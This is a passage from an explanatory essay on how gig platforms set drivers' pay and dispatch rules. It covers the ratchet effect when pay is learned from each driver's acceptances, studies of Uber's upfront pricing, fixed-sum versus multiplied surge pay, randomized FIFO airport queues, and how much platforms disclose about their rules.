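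What counts as a small step depends on how fast drivers learn. If a zone's value moves a tenth of the way to a new estimate every ten seconds, it covers 90 percent of the distance in under four minutes, which is effectively a single jump for a driver who changes habits over weeks. Averaging over several weeks would make the change more gradual, but the dispatcher would then miss the effects of a concert or a rainstorm. A platform could keep two estimates, a fast one for today's conditions and a slow one for drivers' habits.

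### Signs of a cycle

A forecast that alternates between too high and too low from week to week is an obvious warning. With k = 1.2, the forecast in the table changes by −$6.00, then +$7.20, then −$8.64. Each change is −1.2 times the one before, so with full retraining, the size of this ratio is an estimate of k. Real records are noisy, so a platform would need many weeks of data to estimate k well.

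Citywide averages can hide a cycle because one zone gains the drivers that another loses, so the platform has to look at each zone separately. It can also test whether retraining causes the swings by changing how often it retrains. In the forecast example, a full swing takes two retraining periods, so going from weekly to fortnightly retraining should lengthen it from two weeks to four. Swings caused by paydays or the weather would keep their old timing.

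Software for detecting changes in data usually can't identify the cause. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for changes that come from a model's own predictions. The test divides cases into groups, gives each group a fixed prediction in place of the model's own, and swaps the predictions after a set period. If the predictions affect the data, the number of cases in a group should rise or fall depending on which prediction it received. A platform could adapt this by raising the forecast in half its zones and lowering it in the rest, then swapping them after a few weeks. It would have to post forecasts it knew were wrong, and drivers who moved between the two sets of zones would make the effect look larger than it was.

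Gower-Winter and colleagues tested their method on artificial data and on datasets to which they had added feedback. Feedback was easier to detect when the periods between swaps were longer. When there was no feedback, the test falsely detected it in up to 20 percent of runs, well above the 1 percent that its significance threshold should allow. The test also can't distinguish harmless feedback from a growing cycle, so it could raise an alarm when k is 0.5, even though retraining would settle on its own.

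## Learning from what each worker accepts

When a platform uses each driver's own record to set that driver's next offer, drivers have a reason to turn down jobs worth taking.

### Refusing $7 today

Suppose the lowest pay a courier will accept, which economists call the reservation wage, is $6 a job. Today the platform offers $7. If the courier accepts, the platform concludes that it has been paying too much and offers $6 tomorrow. If the courier refuses, the platform concludes that the courier needs more and offers $8.

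Let δ (delta) be the courier's patience, meaning how much a dollar tomorrow is worth today. It is below 1 if the courier needs the money now or may soon quit. The courier's gains over the two days are:

accept: (7 − 6) + δ(6 − 6) = 1

refuse: 0 + δ(8 − 6) = 2δ

Refusing is better if δ is above one half. More generally, as long as both of tomorrow's possible offers are acceptable, refusing is better when:

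δ × (offer after refusing − offer after accepting) > today's offer − reservation wage

The cut after accepting matters as much as the raise after refusing. If the platform kept paying $7 to couriers who accepted, refusing today would raise tomorrow's offer by only $1, and no courier with δ below 1 would give up $1 today for $1 tomorrow.

Workers who accept low pay today teach the payer to offer low pay tomorrow, so workers turn down offers they would otherwise accept. This is called the ratchet effect. Factory workers on piece rates have the same reason to slow down if they expect a good week to lead to a lower rate.

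A small difference in pay is enough if it applies to every later job. The δ on the left then becomes δ/(1 − δ), which is 9 if δ is 0.9, so a courier would give up $1 today for a difference of 12 cents on each later job.

### What the platform gains by remembering

*Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Kala, 2026) models Uber and a driver in this way over two periods. The same reasoning applies to couriers. Suppose each order is worth $10 to the platform before it pays the courier. Three quarters of couriers will work for $6 and the rest need $8, but the platform can't tell them apart. Everyone values tomorrow's money at 90 percent of today's.

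A courier who would otherwise accept $6, but who thinks ahead, knows that refusing today brings an $8 offer tomorrow. The extra $2 tomorrow is worth $1.80 today, so the courier will refuse anything below $7.80 today.

| | Couriers think only of today | Couriers think ahead | Platform promises $6 on both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer today | $6.00 | $7.80 | $6.00 |
| Offer tomorrow after accepting | $6.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
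| Offer tomorrow after refusing | $8.00 | $8.00 | $6.00 |
| Orders completed tomorrow | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Platform profit per courier | $6.15 | $4.80 | $5.70 |

Remembering each courier's answer to a pay offer raises the platform's profit if couriers don't know it is doing this, and lowers it if they do. When couriers know, the platform would earn more by promising to ignore their answers. But they have good reason to doubt that promise, because once some of them have refused $6, the platform can profit by offering them $8.

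No courier in the second column refuses a good offer. The platform pays $7.80 because it knows that couriers would refuse a lower offer. Kala concludes that drivers can raise their pay by turning down some good offers early. This works only if the platform treats a refusal as a sign of a high reservation wage, and a driver can't easily check whether it does.

### Learning more slowly

In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to an action and the other responds. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, study how a system should learn from the responses of people who think ahead. They propose that the system wait before using each response, so that anyone who misleads it benefits only in the distant future.

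Suppose δ is 0.9 per job and today's answer affects only one offer, D jobs from now. The $2 difference in that offer is then worth 2 × 0.9^D dollars today. The courier takes the $7 once the delay reaches seven jobs, when the difference is worth 96 cents. If the difference applies to every offer from then on, the courier takes the $7 only if the delay is at least 29 jobs.

The general result scales pay so that a worker can gain at most 1 from any job. Everything from D jobs onward is then worth at most δ^D/(1 − δ). To stop workers from giving up more than a small amount ε today, it is enough to set:

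D = (1/(1 − δ)) × ln(1/((1 − δ)ε))

rounded up to a whole job. If δ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, the delay is 47 jobs. The platform can get a similar effect by processing answers in batches. It also needs a learning method that tolerates slightly misleading answers, because workers may still refuse offers that are only just worth taking.

Delay becomes impractical when workers are very patient. If a driver cares equally about all future earnings but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of quitting after each job, δ is 0.999 and the formula gives a delay of 9,211 jobs, or almost six years at 130 jobs a month. That covers the worst case, in which one answer could change all later pay from nothing to the maximum. But even if an answer changed later pay by only 10 cents a job, the platform would need a delay of about 4,600 jobs to keep this driver from refusing offers worth an extra $1.

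Forgetting old answers works better here because it limits what a driver can gain by refusing. If an answer changed pay by 10 cents for only nine jobs, a refusal could gain the driver at most 90 cents. The platform could also learn from the average answer of a large group, as in the Lyft simulation that used one acceptance rate for everyone. A single refusal would then hardly affect the driver's own offers, though a group refusing together could still change them.

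A platform that sets pay by learning what workers accept faces the same problem as a seller who sets prices by learning from a buyer's refusals. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013) studies a seller who repeatedly offers goods to one buyer. It proves that if the buyer values future gains as much as present ones, no pricing algorithm can reliably approach the profit available from an honest buyer. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) does much better against a less patient buyer, using a method designed to deter the buyer from refusing acceptable prices.

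### Uber's change in 2022

Until 2022, Uber paid American drivers a fixed rate per mile and per minute, known as the rate card. It then introduced upfront pricing, under which an algorithm sets the pay for each trip and the driver sees it before deciding whether to accept. According to drivers, six states switched in March 2022 and 25 more in September, while 15 others in Kala's data kept the rate card.

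Kala used these dates for a difference-in-differences study, which compares the change in pay where the rule changed with the change where it didn't. The data cover 1.91 million trips between January 2021 and June 2025 by 647 drivers who shared their records with the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, a research group.

For a driver who never refused trips, base pay for a comparable trip fell by $1.27. The drop was about 11 cents smaller for every 10 percentage points added to a driver's rejection rate, or $14 over a month of 130 trips. A driver who refused 26 percent of offers, the average in the sample, therefore lost about $1 a trip.

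Kala also found efficiency gains, with drivers waiting about 1.6 minutes less between trips and passengers paying $2.88 less per trip. The shorter waits could make up for much of the lost pay. Across the whole sample, the average trip paid $16.22 for about 16 minutes of driving, and the average wait was 17 minutes. Taking $1 off the pay and 1.6 minutes off the wait would lower hourly pay only from about $28.90 to $28.50.

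All these figures are uncertain, and Kala marks the draft as preliminary. When the analysis leaves out rejection rates, the estimated fall in pay is 76 cents and could easily be due to chance. A second method gives 69 cents, but the figure in the draft's conclusion is $2.41. The link with rejection rates is statistically significant only at the lenient 10 percent level.

Kala interprets the pattern as evidence that Uber learned each driver's reservation wage and adjusted offers to it. A simpler possible explanation is that drivers received similar offers but accepted different ones. Suppose Uber offers every driver an equal number of $14 and $18 fares for similar trips. A driver who accepts everything averages $16, and one who refuses the $14 offers averages $18. Drivers couldn't select trips by fare like this under the rate card, because they didn't see the fare in advance and similar trips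 paid similar amounts. Upfront pricing could therefore have helped picky drivers even if Uber didn't use anyone's history. It would also have widened the differences in pay between drivers, which Kala treats as further evidence of personalization.

Data on refused offers could help separate the two explanations, but Kala had data only on completed trips. The rejection rates also cover only each driver's most recent three months. Some drivers may have started refusing more offers because of the new system, so the rates may partly be a result of it.

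### The same question in Britain

Binns and colleagues compared records for 114 drivers from the year before and the year after Uber introduced a similar system in Britain in 2023. Their average hourly pay, counting waiting time, fell from £18.52 to £17.07, and 93 of the 114 earned less. Drivers whose pay held steady or rose tended to have somewhat higher acceptance rates.

Kala looked at pay per trip, while the British figures are for pay per hour, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. A driver who accepts more trips may earn less on each one but more over a shift, because they wait less. The British difference was also small.

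Binns and colleagues had no comparison group that stayed on the old system, so they can't say how much of the fall the new system caused. Drivers in their workshop blamed a recruitment drive for some of the extra waiting. The study shows how these drivers' earnings changed, but doesn't compare what Uber offered different drivers for the same trip.

The researchers also tested how well they could predict pay from more than 60 details of each trip, such as its distance and time of day. A model trained on 2022 trips could not predict pay for 2023 trips at all, so much of what drivers knew about pay had probably gone out of date. But a model trained on 2023 trips explained 89 percent of the variation in pay in 2024, so the new rule was regular enough to learn.

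This also limits how much personal treatment can affect pay, unless some of the 60 details describe the driver. Kala likewise attributes only about 2 percent of the variation in American drivers' pay to differences between drivers, though a few percent can still matter to someone who lives on that income.

### Priority for drivers who work the right hours

A platform can treat workers differently without changing anyone's rate of pay. Chen, Luo and Yuan (2024), in *Driving the Drivers*, studied a large ride-hailing company in an unnamed Asian city. The company scored each driver on the previous 30 days' work, with more points for certain hours, mainly midday and night. It showed drivers their score and the formula in the app, and told them that a higher score meant higher priority for trips.

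Chen and colleagues analysed 40,104 of the company's drivers, using the city transport authority's records of every completed ride-hailing trip in December 2018. Drivers who regularly worked at least two favoured hours in a row earned 8 percent more per hour than those who didn't, at the same times and in the same districts. They also received 7 percent more orders and spent 10.5 percent less time waiting. The choice of hours mattered much more than the total number worked.

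These drivers might simply have been better at the job. Chen and colleagues considered whether the drivers chose better places, refused trips more cleverly or drove faster, and concluded that these explanations didn't account for the gap. The two groups worked in nearly the same mix of districts, but the city had only eight districts for about 11 million people, so one group could still have known better streets.

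This study has the clearest evidence about a platform's rule, because the company told drivers what it was. But the researchers couldn't see the scores and had to reconstruct them from completed work. They also can't tell from their data whether refusals affected priority in a way the company didn't disclose.

The score helps the company fill unpopular hours without raising pay in those hours, since drivers receive their reward later. In a simulation, removing the score led the company to raise fares by 7.8 percent. About a tenth more drivers chose flexible schedules, and those who switched were 3.5 percent better off. Riders and the company were worse off.

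A score like this has the opposite effect from the ratchet. A driver may accept a trip that pays 50 cents too little because the points for completing it are worth more than that. The driver's record then makes low pay look more acceptable to the driver than it is. If the company later removed the score, drivers would probably refuse more trips than their past behaviour had suggested.

### The dispute over wage discrimination

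*On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Dubal, 2023) argues that platforms use detailed data about workers to give them different and unpredictable hourly pay for similar work. Dubal, a law professor, spent several years studying drivers who were organizing for better conditions. The term "algorithmic wage discrimination" extends to wages the idea of price discrimination, in which a shop charges each customer as much as that customer will pay. A platform can do this without considering race or sex. Dubal proposes a legal restriction that workers couldn't sign away.

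Uber rejects the claim that it personalizes fares. Its spokesperson told the San Francisco Public Press that drivers "aren't punished for turning down trips" and that upfront pricing lets them decide which trips are worth their time. Seeing the fare in advance makes the option to refuse more useful, but it doesn't show drivers how Uber sets the offers.

Critics often cite what Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors in February 2024 about targeting trips to drivers according to their preferences and "behavioral patterns". He described the aim as "the right trip at the right price to the right driver". This could mean sending airport trips to drivers who like them, or it could mean paying less to drivers who will accept less.

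Drivers have tried to test this themselves. WFDD (2023) reported on two brothers who opened their Uber apps in the same room and saw nearly identical jobs at slightly different pay. Tests like this show that offers can differ, but not why. Uber might have been using the brothers' histories or testing prices at random.

Surveys have a similar weakness. Two campaign groups surveyed 2,552 Uber drivers recruited through Facebook advertisements. Of those who had declined low fares, 73 percent said they then received fewer offers or only more low ones. Uber objects that the sample is unrepresentative and leaves out many part-time drivers, since everyone in it drove at least ten hours a week. Drivers may also remember a quiet spell better when it follows a refusal. Low offers are common at quiet times, so some refusals would be followed by fewer offers even if Uber ignored the refusals.

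A court may get better evidence from a collective action that Worker Info Exchange International filed in Amsterdam in September 2026 for Uber drivers in seven European countries. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reports the group's claim that affected British drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021. The group also alleges that Uber breaks European data-protection law by subjecting drivers to fully automated decisions, including profiling, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026). These allegations come from one side. The group's name also links it to Worker Info Exchange, the nonprofit that helped Binns and colleagues collect their data, so the lawsuit and the study aren't fully independent.

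Drivers could run a stronger test without access to Uber's code. A few hundred volunteers with similar records could draw lots to decide who would refuse all trips below a set rate for a month and who would accept nearly everything. Pairs from the two groups could then sit side by side and record what Uber offered each driver for the same trips. A consistent gap between the groups would be strong evidence that Uber uses past refusals to set pay. Finding no gap would support Uber's denial, at least for refusals made over a single month.

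## Setting pay and queue rules so that accepting pays

If a platform sets pay by the trip and ignores the driver's record, nobody gains by refusing a good job today to get better offers tomorrow, but drivers will still refuse jobs worth less than the next one they expect. The platform can try to predict those refusals, or it can change the pay or the queue so that drivers gain nothing by refusing. A rule is incentive compatible if the behaviour the platform wants, such as accepting every offer, is also the worker's best response.

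### Earnings per hour

The theory behind one such change at Uber comes from Garg and Nazerzadeh (2021), in *Driver Surge Pricing*. Nazerzadeh worked at Uber as well as at the University of Southern California. They start with a single driver in a city where conditions never change:

earnings per hour = average pay per accepted trip ÷ (average wait for an acceptable request + average length of an accepted trip)

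A driver who refuses some trips may earn more on the rest but waits longer for them. Suppose requests come every five minutes on average, half of them for 10-minute trips and half for 40-minute trips, and every trip pays 50 cents a minute. A driver who accepts everything averages $12.50 every 30 minutes, or $25 an hour. A driver who takes only the long trips waits an average of ten minutes for each one and earns $20 every 50 minutes, or $24 an hour. Garg and Nazerzadeh prove that in this setting accepting everything is best for any mix of trip lengths, as long as every trip pays the same rate per minute.

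### Why multiplying fares fails

Surge pay changes this, because a surge can begin or end while the driver is on a trip. Garg and Nazerzadeh let the city switch at random between ordinary times and surges, and assume that a trip keeps the pay rate in force when it began. The driver's hourly earnings are then:

R = μ₁R₁ + μ₂R₂

R₁ and R₂ are the driver's hourly earnings in ordinary times and in surges. μ₁ and μ₂ are the shares of time the driver spends waiting in each state or on trips that began in it. Drivers can change these shares by choosing their trips. In particular, a driver who starts a long trip just before a surge ends keeps earning surge pay long afterwards.

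Suppose base pay is $30 an hour and a surge is about to end. A driver can take a 10-minute trip now and then go back to base pay, or decline it, wait two minutes and get a 40-minute trip at surge pay. The table compares earnings over the 42 minutes, ignoring any waiting after the surge.

| | Doubled fares | Base fares plus $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the short trip | $10 + $16 = $26 | $15 + $16 = $31 |
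| Decline and take the long trip | $40 | $20 + $10 = $30 |

Declining earns the driver an extra $14 when fares are doubled, but loses $1 under the fixed supplement. That $1 is the base pay lost during the two minutes of waiting. The size of the supplement makes no difference, because the driver collects it once either way. With a multiplier, declining is better whenever surge fares are more than about 1.07 times base fares. The fixed supplement makes accepting only slightly better, and a two-minute wait for the next ordinary trip would wipe out the $1 advantage.

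Outside a surge, drivers have a reason to refuse long trips, because a long trip at base pay may keep them busy through the next surge. Garg and Nazerzadeh prove that when pay is proportional to trip length, a driver's best strategy can be to refuse short trips during a surge and long trips outside it. They quote a driver who especially disliked short trips "in a waning surge zone".

A fixed supplement can also give drivers a reason to refuse trips if the surge lasts. In the unchanging city above, suppose every trip pays an extra $10. Drivers then earn $45 an hour whether they accept every trip or only the 10-minute ones. With any larger supplement, they earn more by refusing the long trips. A multiplier therefore suits a surge that lasts all day, while a fixed supplement suits one that ends after a trip or two.

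Garg and Nazerzadeh also derive a rule that makes accepting every trip the best response:

pay = m × length + z × q(length)

Here m is a rate per minute, z is an amount of money, and q is the probability that the city will be in the other state when the trip ends. Both m and z differ between surges and ordinary times. If surges last 15 minutes on average, with an average of an hour between them, q is about 45 percent for a 10-minute surge trip and 77 percent for a 40-minute one, so the second part of the pay is 1.7 times as large for the long trip. A multiplier would make the surge payment four times as large for the long trip, and a fixed sum would make it the same for both. The fixed sum is closer to the ideal rule and much easier to show on a map.

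When surges pay far more than ordinary times, neither this rule nor any other pay rule for ordinary trips can get drivers to accept the long ones, because they would lose too much by missing the next surge. The platform would have to narrow that gap in earnings. The model also covers only one driver at a time, so it leaves out drivers who log off together to trigger a surge.

### The RideAustin test

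RideAustin, a nonprofit ride-hailing company in Austin, Texas, published its trip records. Garg and Nazerzadeh used 503,383 trips by 3,811 drivers over about eight weeks in early 2017. Surge pay, which the company calculated by multiplying the fare, applied to 30 percent of the trips.

The researchers worked out the company's fare formula, then recalculated each surge fare as the ordinary fare plus a fixed sum. They chose the sums so that drivers' total pay at each surge level stayed the same, with pay rising for short trips and falling for long ones.

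They estimated the gain from accepting a trip by comparing the driver who took it with another driver who had recently dropped off a passenger nearby and was still free. The estimate was the difference between the two drivers' earnings over the next 90 minutes.

With multiplied fares, a higher surge made long trips more valuable but not short ones. Even at high surge levels, drivers would often have earned more by refusing a short trip. With fixed sums, trips of all lengths became more valuable as the surge rose, and short trips during high surges gained about $15 an hour. Hourly earnings also varied slightly less across shifts, with the standard deviation falling from $16.97 to $15.83 while the average stayed at about $32.

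The researchers recalculated the pay for Austin trips that had already taken place, so no driver responded to the new fares. Their results are a good reason to prefer fixed sums when surges are short, but they don't show how much acceptance would rise. In a further simulation, the researchers reversed the surge levels so that very high surges became normal. Neither kind of surge pay then worked, and drivers would have done better on average to refuse most trips at the lower surge levels.

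Uber had already begun to adopt fixed sums when the paper came out, with an adjustment for very long trips. A driver's map that used to show "1.6x" over a busy district would instead show a dollar amount. Nazerzadeh's job at Uber is a reason for outsiders to check the analysis, and they can do so using the public data and code. Uber has since moved many American drivers to upfront pricing, so the 2021 description may not match what those drivers see today.

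### Prices over space and time

Surge pay usually depends on where a trip starts. A driver also cares where it ends, and what will happen at the starting point in ten minutes. *Spatio-Temporal Pricing for Ridesharing Platforms* (Ma, Fang and Parkes, 2018) proposes prices that account for all of this.

In one of their examples, the Super Bowl is due to end in ten minutes and three drivers are working nearby. Riders at the stadium will pay far more after the game than they will now. If the platform prices each zone by current conditions alone, a driver who leaves the stadium with a passenger before the end nets at most $5 for the evening, while one who refuses the trip and waits nets $25 (taking the example's figures as dollars). The refusal also helps riders, because somebody who badly wants a ride gets one.

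Ma and colleagues base their prices on what one more driver at a given place and time would add to the total benefit of riders and drivers, after costs. They write this as Φ (phi). The price of a trip is:

price = Φ(origin, now) − Φ(destination, on arrival) + cost of the trip

Suppose an extra driver at the stadium is worth $70 when the game ends. A long trip costs the driver $20 and finishes at the end of the evening, when an extra driver is worth nothing, so its price is 70 − 0 + 20 = $90. A shorter trip costs $10 and ends where an extra driver is worth −$5, because stopping work early costs the driver $5. Its price is 70 − (−5) + 10 = $85. Both trips leave the driver $70 better off, so the driver has no reason to decline one and wait for the other.

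Before the game ends, the platform uses the same calculation to decide who should carry a passenger and who should wait by the stadium. If a driver ignores the plan, the platform makes a new one from everybody's current position, without fining the driver or taking the refusal into account. In the example, a driver who stays in another zone instead of heading for the stadium loses $10 from that point on, but would have earned $50 by following the plan.

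Ma and colleagues prove that following every dispatch is an equilibrium at every point in the evening, even after a driver has ignored the plan. They also prove that no rule can make following dispatches a driver's best choice regardless of what others do while also producing the greatest total benefit, covering its own costs, charging no rider more than the trip is worth to them, and treating people in the same position alike.

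To set these prices, the platform must know where and when every driver will become available during the planning period, which might be half an hour. It must also know every trip that riders will want, what each rider would pay, and the time and cost of every journey. Drivers must know that the platform's information is right. The theory also assumes that drivers have the same costs, keep working to the end of the period and don't care where they finish, and that riders won't wait. If drivers want to end up near home, prices with these properties may not exist. Riders can also gain by misstating what they would pay.

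The evidence comes from simulated riders and drivers. For the end of a sports event, Ma and colleagues generated 1,000 random cases for each level of demand. Their prices produced a much larger total benefit than prices based on current conditions, especially when many people wanted to leave. Utilization fell as the crowd grew, because more drivers waited at the stadium for the game to end. A platform that judged these prices by utilization would therefore have rated them lower for sending drivers where riders needed them most.

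### The airport queue

Ma also studied a simpler problem in *Randomized FIFO Mechanisms* (Castro, Ma and colleagues, 2021), where all trips start in one place, an airport. Even there, the platform may not be able to even out pay across trips. Short trips from Chicago's O'Hare paid an average of $10 to $20, and long ones around $60. Tripling the short fares would drive riders away, and the platform couldn't cut pay for long trips much because it had promised drivers minimum rates per mile and per minute.

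Ride-hailing platforms used to send airport trips to the closest driver, which encouraged drivers to crowd around the terminals. Many now keep a virtual queue. Drivers wait in a designated area, and the platform offers each trip to the driver who has waited longest (first in, first out, or FIFO). A driver at the front who refuses a trip keeps their place and gets another offer within seconds, so the driver loses almost nothing by refusing, but the rider has to keep waiting.

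Castro, Nazerzadeh and colleagues illustrate the damage with an invented airport where eight drivers arrive and ten riders request trips each minute. One of those trips is worth $75 to a driver, six are worth $25, and three are worth $15. Drivers could earn $20 an hour elsewhere, so each minute of waiting costs them 33 cents. Riders cancel after two refusals.

A driver offered a $25 trip would be willing to wait up to 150 minutes for a $75 trip instead. A $75 trip comes up every minute, so the first 150 drivers in line all refuse the $25 trip. Its rider gives up after two refusals, so only the $75 trips go ahead. Drivers keep joining until the queue is 225 long, when the wait costs them $75, as much as the trip pays, and they gain nothing by being there.

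The platform can skip the drivers who will refuse by offering $25 trips starting from position 150 in the queue and $15 trips starting from position 360. Drivers there accept because they get to skip the rest of the wait. Castro and colleagues call this direct FIFO and prove that it completes as many trips as possible. However, drivers near the front never get offers of medium-paid trips, even if they would like one. At Midway, Chicago's other airport, the drivers who had waited longest would get no trips back downtown, and many would consider this unfair.

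Under randomized FIFO, the platform divides the queue into sections and offers each trip first to a random driver in the front section. If that driver refuses, the platform offers the trip to a random driver in the next section, and so on.

In the example, the first section is just the front of the line, where drivers take only the $75 trips. The second runs from position 180 to 360. Nine trips a minute reach these 180 drivers, so each gets an offer about every 20 minutes. A driver who refuses a $15 trip has a 1-in-30 chance each minute of being offered $25 instead. That chance of an extra $10 is worth 33 cents a minute, which equals the cost of waiting, so the driver gains nothing by refusing.

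The table compares this rule with the alternatives. Net earnings are the value of the trip minus the cost of waiting.

| Rule | Trips per minute | Average wait for a trip | Average net earnings | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict FIFO | 1 | 225 minutes | $0 | $0 |
| Direct FIFO | 8 | 45 minutes | $15 | $0 |
| Random driver from the whole queue | 8 | 45 minutes | $15 | $22 |
| Randomized FIFO with two sections | 8 | 45 minutes | $15 | $9 |
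| Immediate assignment, no refusals | 8 | None | $30 | $17 |

Choosing drivers at random from the whole queue also stops them from holding out for better trips, but it makes their earnings depend heavily on luck. Randomized FIFO reduces the role of luck by giving the best trips to the drivers who have waited longest. If riders tolerate more refusals, the platform can divide the queue into more sections, which further reduces the differences in drivers' earnings.

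Castro and colleagues ran a more realistic test using Chicago's public records of 4.53 million ride-hailing trips from O'Hare between November 2018 and March 2020. They simulated 12 ride requests a minute and assumed that riders cancelled after 12 refusals. Under strict FIFO, the number of completed trips soon stopped rising as more drivers arrived, because riders with cheaper requests cancelled before reaching a driver willing to take them. Randomized FIFO completed as many trips as possible. With ten drivers arriving a minute, strict FIFO could match it only if riders tolerated more than 100 refusals, or over 15 minutes of waiting.

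The trips and fares were real, but the drivers' decisions came from the model. Castro and colleagues had to leave out the 43 percent of trips with no recorded destination, including many well-paid trips to the suburbs. They expect that including those trips would have made strict FIFO look even worse. They also ignored differences in what drivers could earn after each drop-off, although these differences would change how attractive each trip was.

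Platforms have also tried penalties. Castro and colleagues report that Uber and Lyft could move drivers to the back of an airport queue for refusing trips. Such penalties can improve on strict FIFO, but none can beat randomized FIFO on completed trips, revenue or drivers' total earnings. A shorter queue means less waiting for everyone, but it also makes being moved to the back a weaker penalty.

Another option is to serve the newest arrival first. Drivers would then lose priority as they waited, so they would have no reason to hold out. But this would seem very unfair, and drivers could regain priority by logging off and on again.

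### Turning riders away to make drivers move

Platforms can also influence drivers by choosing which requests to serve. Afèche, Liu and Maglaras (2023), in *Ride-Hailing Networks with Strategic Drivers*, study a city with a busy zone and a quiet zone. More riders want to leave the busy zone than to enter it, so drivers pile up in the quiet one. They can wait there for a passenger or drive back empty at their own expense. Such imbalances can be large; on one Manhattan route, about ten times as many taxi trips ran in one direction as in the other during the morning rush.

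Afèche and colleagues find that the platform can sometimes increase its revenue by rejecting riders in the quiet zone even though drivers are idle there. Suppose ten drivers are waiting in the quiet zone, which gets 30 requests an hour, so a new arrival would wait 20 minutes. If the platform rejects half the requests, the wait doubles to 40 minutes. If drivers won't wait more than 20 minutes, five of them will leave, and they can serve riders in the busy zone.

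This works only when there are enough drivers to leave some idle, but not so many that the platform can already serve everyone. Rejecting requests is most useful when the imbalance is large, driving empty is expensive, and the busy zone has few local trips. When local trips are few, a driver who goes to the busy zone is likely to end up back in the quiet one, so they need a stronger incentive to go.

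Riders in the quiet zone lose service, and drivers may lose too, because driving empty uses fuel and waiting doesn't. In some cases the platform earns more even though drivers' profits fall and fewer of them choose to work. In others, the platform increases revenue without reducing drivers' profits.

These results come from a theoretical model with fixed fares. Afèche and colleagues note that real platforms turn requests away, openly or by quoting long waits, but they have no evidence that any platform does it to get idle drivers to move. A bonus for driving to the busy zone would serve the same purpose without turning riders away, though the platform would have to pay for it.

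### Assigning jobs without a right to refuse

A platform can avoid the problem by not letting workers refuse trips. In the airport example, this raises drivers' average net earnings from $15 to $30, because nobody spends time waiting for a better trip. Zhang and colleagues also found higher average earnings under automatic assignment when they simulated Singapore taxis.

Luck can make a driver's pay differ a lot from the average. Castro and colleagues point out that a driver who has queued for two hours might get a $9 trip or one worth more than $60, and they expect some drivers to quit because of this. The platform could pool some of the fares or pay drivers for time spent waiting, but it would then take on risk that drivers now carry.

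Hourly pay goes furthest in this direction. Afèche and colleagues give the example of Via, a ride-hailing company that paid some drivers by the hour and told them where to go. In their model, when a platform has this much control, drivers sit idle only once there are enough of them to serve every rider. When drivers choose where to go, the platform needs extra drivers, because some will leave the quiet zone only after a long enough queue of drivers has built up there.

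Afèche and colleagues calculate that fuller control could raise a platform's revenue by 50 or 100 percent or more at realistic imbalances. These figures are upper limits. Gains that large depend on many more drivers joining, which limits how much each driver benefits.

Even if a platform bans refusals, drivers can still log off before a bad trip arrives, avoid a district or stop working for the platform. The law may also limit such bans. California's Proposition 22, a 2020 measure on app-based work, treats drivers as contractors if, among other conditions, the company doesn't require them to accept any particular request to keep their access to the app.

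### Comparing the rules

| Rule | What the platform must know | Simplicity for drivers | Variation in earnings | Freedom to refuse | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge as a multiple | Demand and supply in each zone | One number on a map | Higher in the Austin records | Kept | Long the standard in ride-hailing |
| Surge as a fixed sum | The same, plus typical trip lengths | One number on a map | About 7 percent lower in the recalculation | Kept | Uber deployed it; Austin pay recalculated |
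| Space-time prices | All trips, drivers, costs and riders' valuations for the period ahead | A different price for each route and time | None between drivers in the same position, in theory | Kept | Simulated |
| Strict airport FIFO | Order of arrival | Very simple | Low, but so are net earnings | Kept | Deployed |
| Randomized FIFO | Trip values, arrival rates and the cost of waiting | Harder to check, because of the lottery | Low if riders are patient | Kept | Simulated |
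| Rejecting riders | Demand, travel times and driving costs by zone | Drivers see only fewer offers | Not studied | Kept, with fewer offers | Theory |
| Automatic assignment | Locations of riders and drivers | Simple | High unless the platform pools pay | Lost or penalized | Grab uses it, as does DiDi for short trips |

Fixed-sum surge pay has the strongest practical case. It needs little extra information, and a driver can check that the promised $10 arrived. Space-time prices achieve more in theory, but an error in the forecast would change the price of every trip, and a driver couldn't easily tell a mistake from an unfair offer. Randomized FIFO looks like the best candidate for a live trial at an airport, where the platform already knows the queue and the usual mix of trips.

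Even there, accepting would pay only for drivers who resemble those in Castro and colleagues' model, which gives every driver the same cost of waiting. A driver who has a second app open, or who has to collect a child at four, may still be right to refuse a trip that the rule makes worth taking for everyone else.

Better rules may also attract more drivers. In the O'Hare simulation, once more drivers arrived than riders, average net earnings fell to zero under every queue rule that let drivers refuse trips. Randomized FIFO still completed more trips than strict FIFO, with a shorter average wait, but drivers joined the queue until they were no better off than if they had left the airport empty.

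## Deciding what to tell workers about the rule

A rule that makes it worthwhile to accept offers works only if workers know about it. Under randomized FIFO, for example, an airport driver who still expects another offer within seconds will keep refusing $15 trips. So the platform must decide how much to explain, and it may worry that drivers will use the explanation against it.

### Rules, trips and demand

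A platform can disclose the rule itself, such as how it picks a driver for each request. It can show a trip's destination and pay before the driver accepts. It can also show the state of demand, as a surge map does. Drivers can have one kind of information without the others; with Uber's upfront fares, for example, a driver sees what a trip pays but not how Uber calculated it.

Trip details mostly affect which offers drivers take. Hiding these details doesn't stop drivers from being choosy. Some Uber drivers used to phone riders to ask where they were going, then cancel. If drivers see the destination before accepting, they can refuse before the rider starts waiting for them.

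Information about demand mostly affects where drivers wait, and too many of them may act on it. In the two-zone city, only ten drivers needed to move to the centre. Telling ten of the suburb's drivers about the centre's higher earnings would therefore work better than telling everyone, at least until the others found out. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, 2026) cites work by Candogan and Wu on how much a platform should reveal about demand to steer drivers.

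### What secrecy costs

The case for hiding the rule is that workers can't exploit it if they don't know it. In the Nairobi experiment, both rules made larger errors once participants knew them.

But the couriers who hung phones in trees worked out Amazon's rule for themselves. Workers who can't see a rule will guess at it, and Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study what happens when they guess slightly wrong. They define the price of opacity as:

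price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Here f is the actual rule and f̂ is what people think it is. The first term is the error rate of f when people respond to f̂, and the second is its error rate when they respond to f. If the first term is larger, the platform would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

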